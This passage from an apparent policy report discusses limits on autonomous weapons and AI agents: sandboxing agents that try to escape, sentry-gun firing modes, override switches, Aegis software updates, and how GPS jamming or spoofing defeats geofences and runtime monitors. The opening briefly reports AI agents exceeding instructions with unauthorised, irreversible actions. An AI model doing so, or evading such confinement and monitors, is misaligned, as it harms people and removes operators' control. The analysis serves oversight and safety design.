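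Written instructions are a weaker limit than any of these checks. Blycha and colleagues cite published incidents in which general AI agents, not military defence systems, exceeded their instructions and took unauthorised, irreversible actions. Engineers can put a firmer limit outside the agent. The same paper describes an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to an isolated part of a computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. A military could confine a network-defence agent in the same way, so that it could not reach foreign machines whatever it concluded about the source of an attack.

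### The Super aEgis II

South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun shows that a technical limit can depend heavily on the customer. The gun can warn people through a loudspeaker before it shoots. When prospective buyers asked for safeguards, its maker, DODAAM, gave it three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. In the second, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it. Asian Scientist's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) says the password was meant to allay fears that the gun would engage on its own without warning.

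The password is an authorisation check that shows someone who knows it has unlocked the gun, but it provides no information about the person in the gun's sights. A crew that expected an infiltration could unlock the gun at dusk and leave it unlocked. A customer could also stop using the password by changing the configuration, because the other two modes stayed in the product.

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the company was also reportedly working on software that would tell friend from foe by uniform. That might protect a country's own soldiers, but it would do little for civilians, who wear no uniform. An enemy could also fool it by wearing a captured uniform. An older South Korean gun, the SGR-A1, can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. It alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire.

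Measured results are missing on how often the Super aEgis II picks the wrong person. The manufacturer advertises how far away it can detect a person, which is not a measure of that error rate. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* mentions reported tests by South Korea's military in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, but gives no results. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the armistice bans such weapons from the zone and that nobody has fielded them there, though tests could still have taken place.

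Air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use the gun, but no published trial appears to give its false-alarm rate, its success at recognising surrender or its performance in a crowd. If 200 harmless people came near a base's fence each day, an error rate of 0.5% would produce one wrong target a day. A buyer would need to know whether the real rate was ten times lower or ten times higher. Customers insisted on a password, which was sensible given this uncertainty.

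### Override switches and configuration changes

Many military systems are designed to let operators bypass their safety devices. Naval equipment often has a "battle short" switch, which bypasses the interlocks that would normally shut it down, for example when it overheats. A captain would rather ruin a radar than lose the ship. The interlocks protect machinery, and bypassing them doesn't change what a weapon may shoot at, but the same reasoning applies to limits on targets. Arkin's design let a human override the governor, with safeguards to make that person responsible for the decision.

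An override is less dangerous if it lifts only one limit, and only for a short time. If a single switch disables the geofence, the target library and the IFF veto, a crew that needs to disable one of them has to disable all three.

Configuration changes attract less attention than overrides because they are part of ordinary work. In January 2024, while American destroyers were shooting down Houthi weapons, instructors studied the recorded data to improve the ships' radar tuning and weapon set-up. Military Times' *What the Navy is learning from its fight in the Red Sea* (2024) quotes an officer who wanted the ships to have "maximum defensive capability at all times". That aim was reasonable for ships under attack, but it leaves out the friendly and civilian aircraft nearby.

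Two months later Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics, said that crews were tailoring their systems to the Houthis instead of to Russia or China. In Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024), he gave "certain speed characteristics" as an example of what they might focus on. The Tornado inquiry had recommended fitting Patriot's criteria to the actual enemy in the same way. This can make a system safer if it excludes weapons the enemy doesn't have. But slow drones fly at the speed of light aircraft, so criteria fitted to them can also include harmless traffic.

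### Software updates

The Red Sea campaign also showed how quickly the software can change. After the first engagement in October 2023, the Navy took about 40 days to retrieve and analyse a ship's data. By January 2025 this took 48 hours, plus a few hours for final checks, according to Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, quoted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. A process called Aegis Speed to Capability lets the Navy send out small changes without waiting for the next major version. Marks reported that some ships in the region already had updates against drones and that the updates were very successful.

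He would not say what the updates changed, for security reasons. The scope of the ships' weapons widened if the updates altered which tracks the software treated as threats, but not if they only helped the radar detect drones. The Navy authorised the change either way, but outsiders can't tell which kind it was.

The Navy tests such changes before sending them out. The Abraham Lincoln carrier group tried them before ships in the Middle East received them, according to Navy Times. Druggan had earlier described testing each new version ashore, then testing the exact configuration for each ship, because small differences in hardware can matter. By 2021 the main version of Aegis was getting two significant upgrades a year.

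The Navy had also been cutting the number of Aegis versions in service from 13 to three. Having fewer versions makes it cheaper to improve many ships at once and easier to know what each one is running, but a mistake in the shared code can reach dozens of ships. The IFF fault on the Gettysburg was partly a problem in shared software, though no public finding attributes it to the rapid updates.

Tests of an update tend to focus on whether it stops the new threat. To check whether the update also widens the system's scope, testers need a fixed set of tracks that the system must never engage, such as a light aircraft without a transponder, a returning jet with a failed radio and a helicopter on a rescue flight. They would replay the whole set after each change. If the new version engages a track that the old one did not, someone with the authority to accept that risk should have to approve the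 update.

Software updates can also remove a limit altogether. In January 2025 DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's civilian drones, stopped blocking flights into restricted areas in the United States. The drones' motors and satellite receivers stayed the same, but the software now shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that responsibility belonged to the pilot.

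### Jamming and false positions

An enemy can weaken a geofence by jamming the faint signals of navigation satellites, which requires no access to the weapon's software. A drone that loses these signals must estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and the error in that estimate grows with time. A constant error of b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five, three times the 150-metre margin.

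Spoofing, which sends false satellite signals, is worse because the drone may not detect it. In 2012, a University of Texas at Austin team spoofed a small helicopter drone hovering in New Mexico. The false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot made it descend, and a human pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground. Spoofing could also send an interceptor across its boundary while its position display showed it inside.

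A runtime monitor cannot detect a false position if it relies on the same position data as the controller it checks. It needs an independent measurement, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a ground radar that tracks the drone. If that measurement disagrees with the controller's position, the cautious response is for the drone to turn back. However, this lets the enemy send every interceptor home by creating a disagreement, and a commander under attack will be tempted to tell the crew to ignore the warning.
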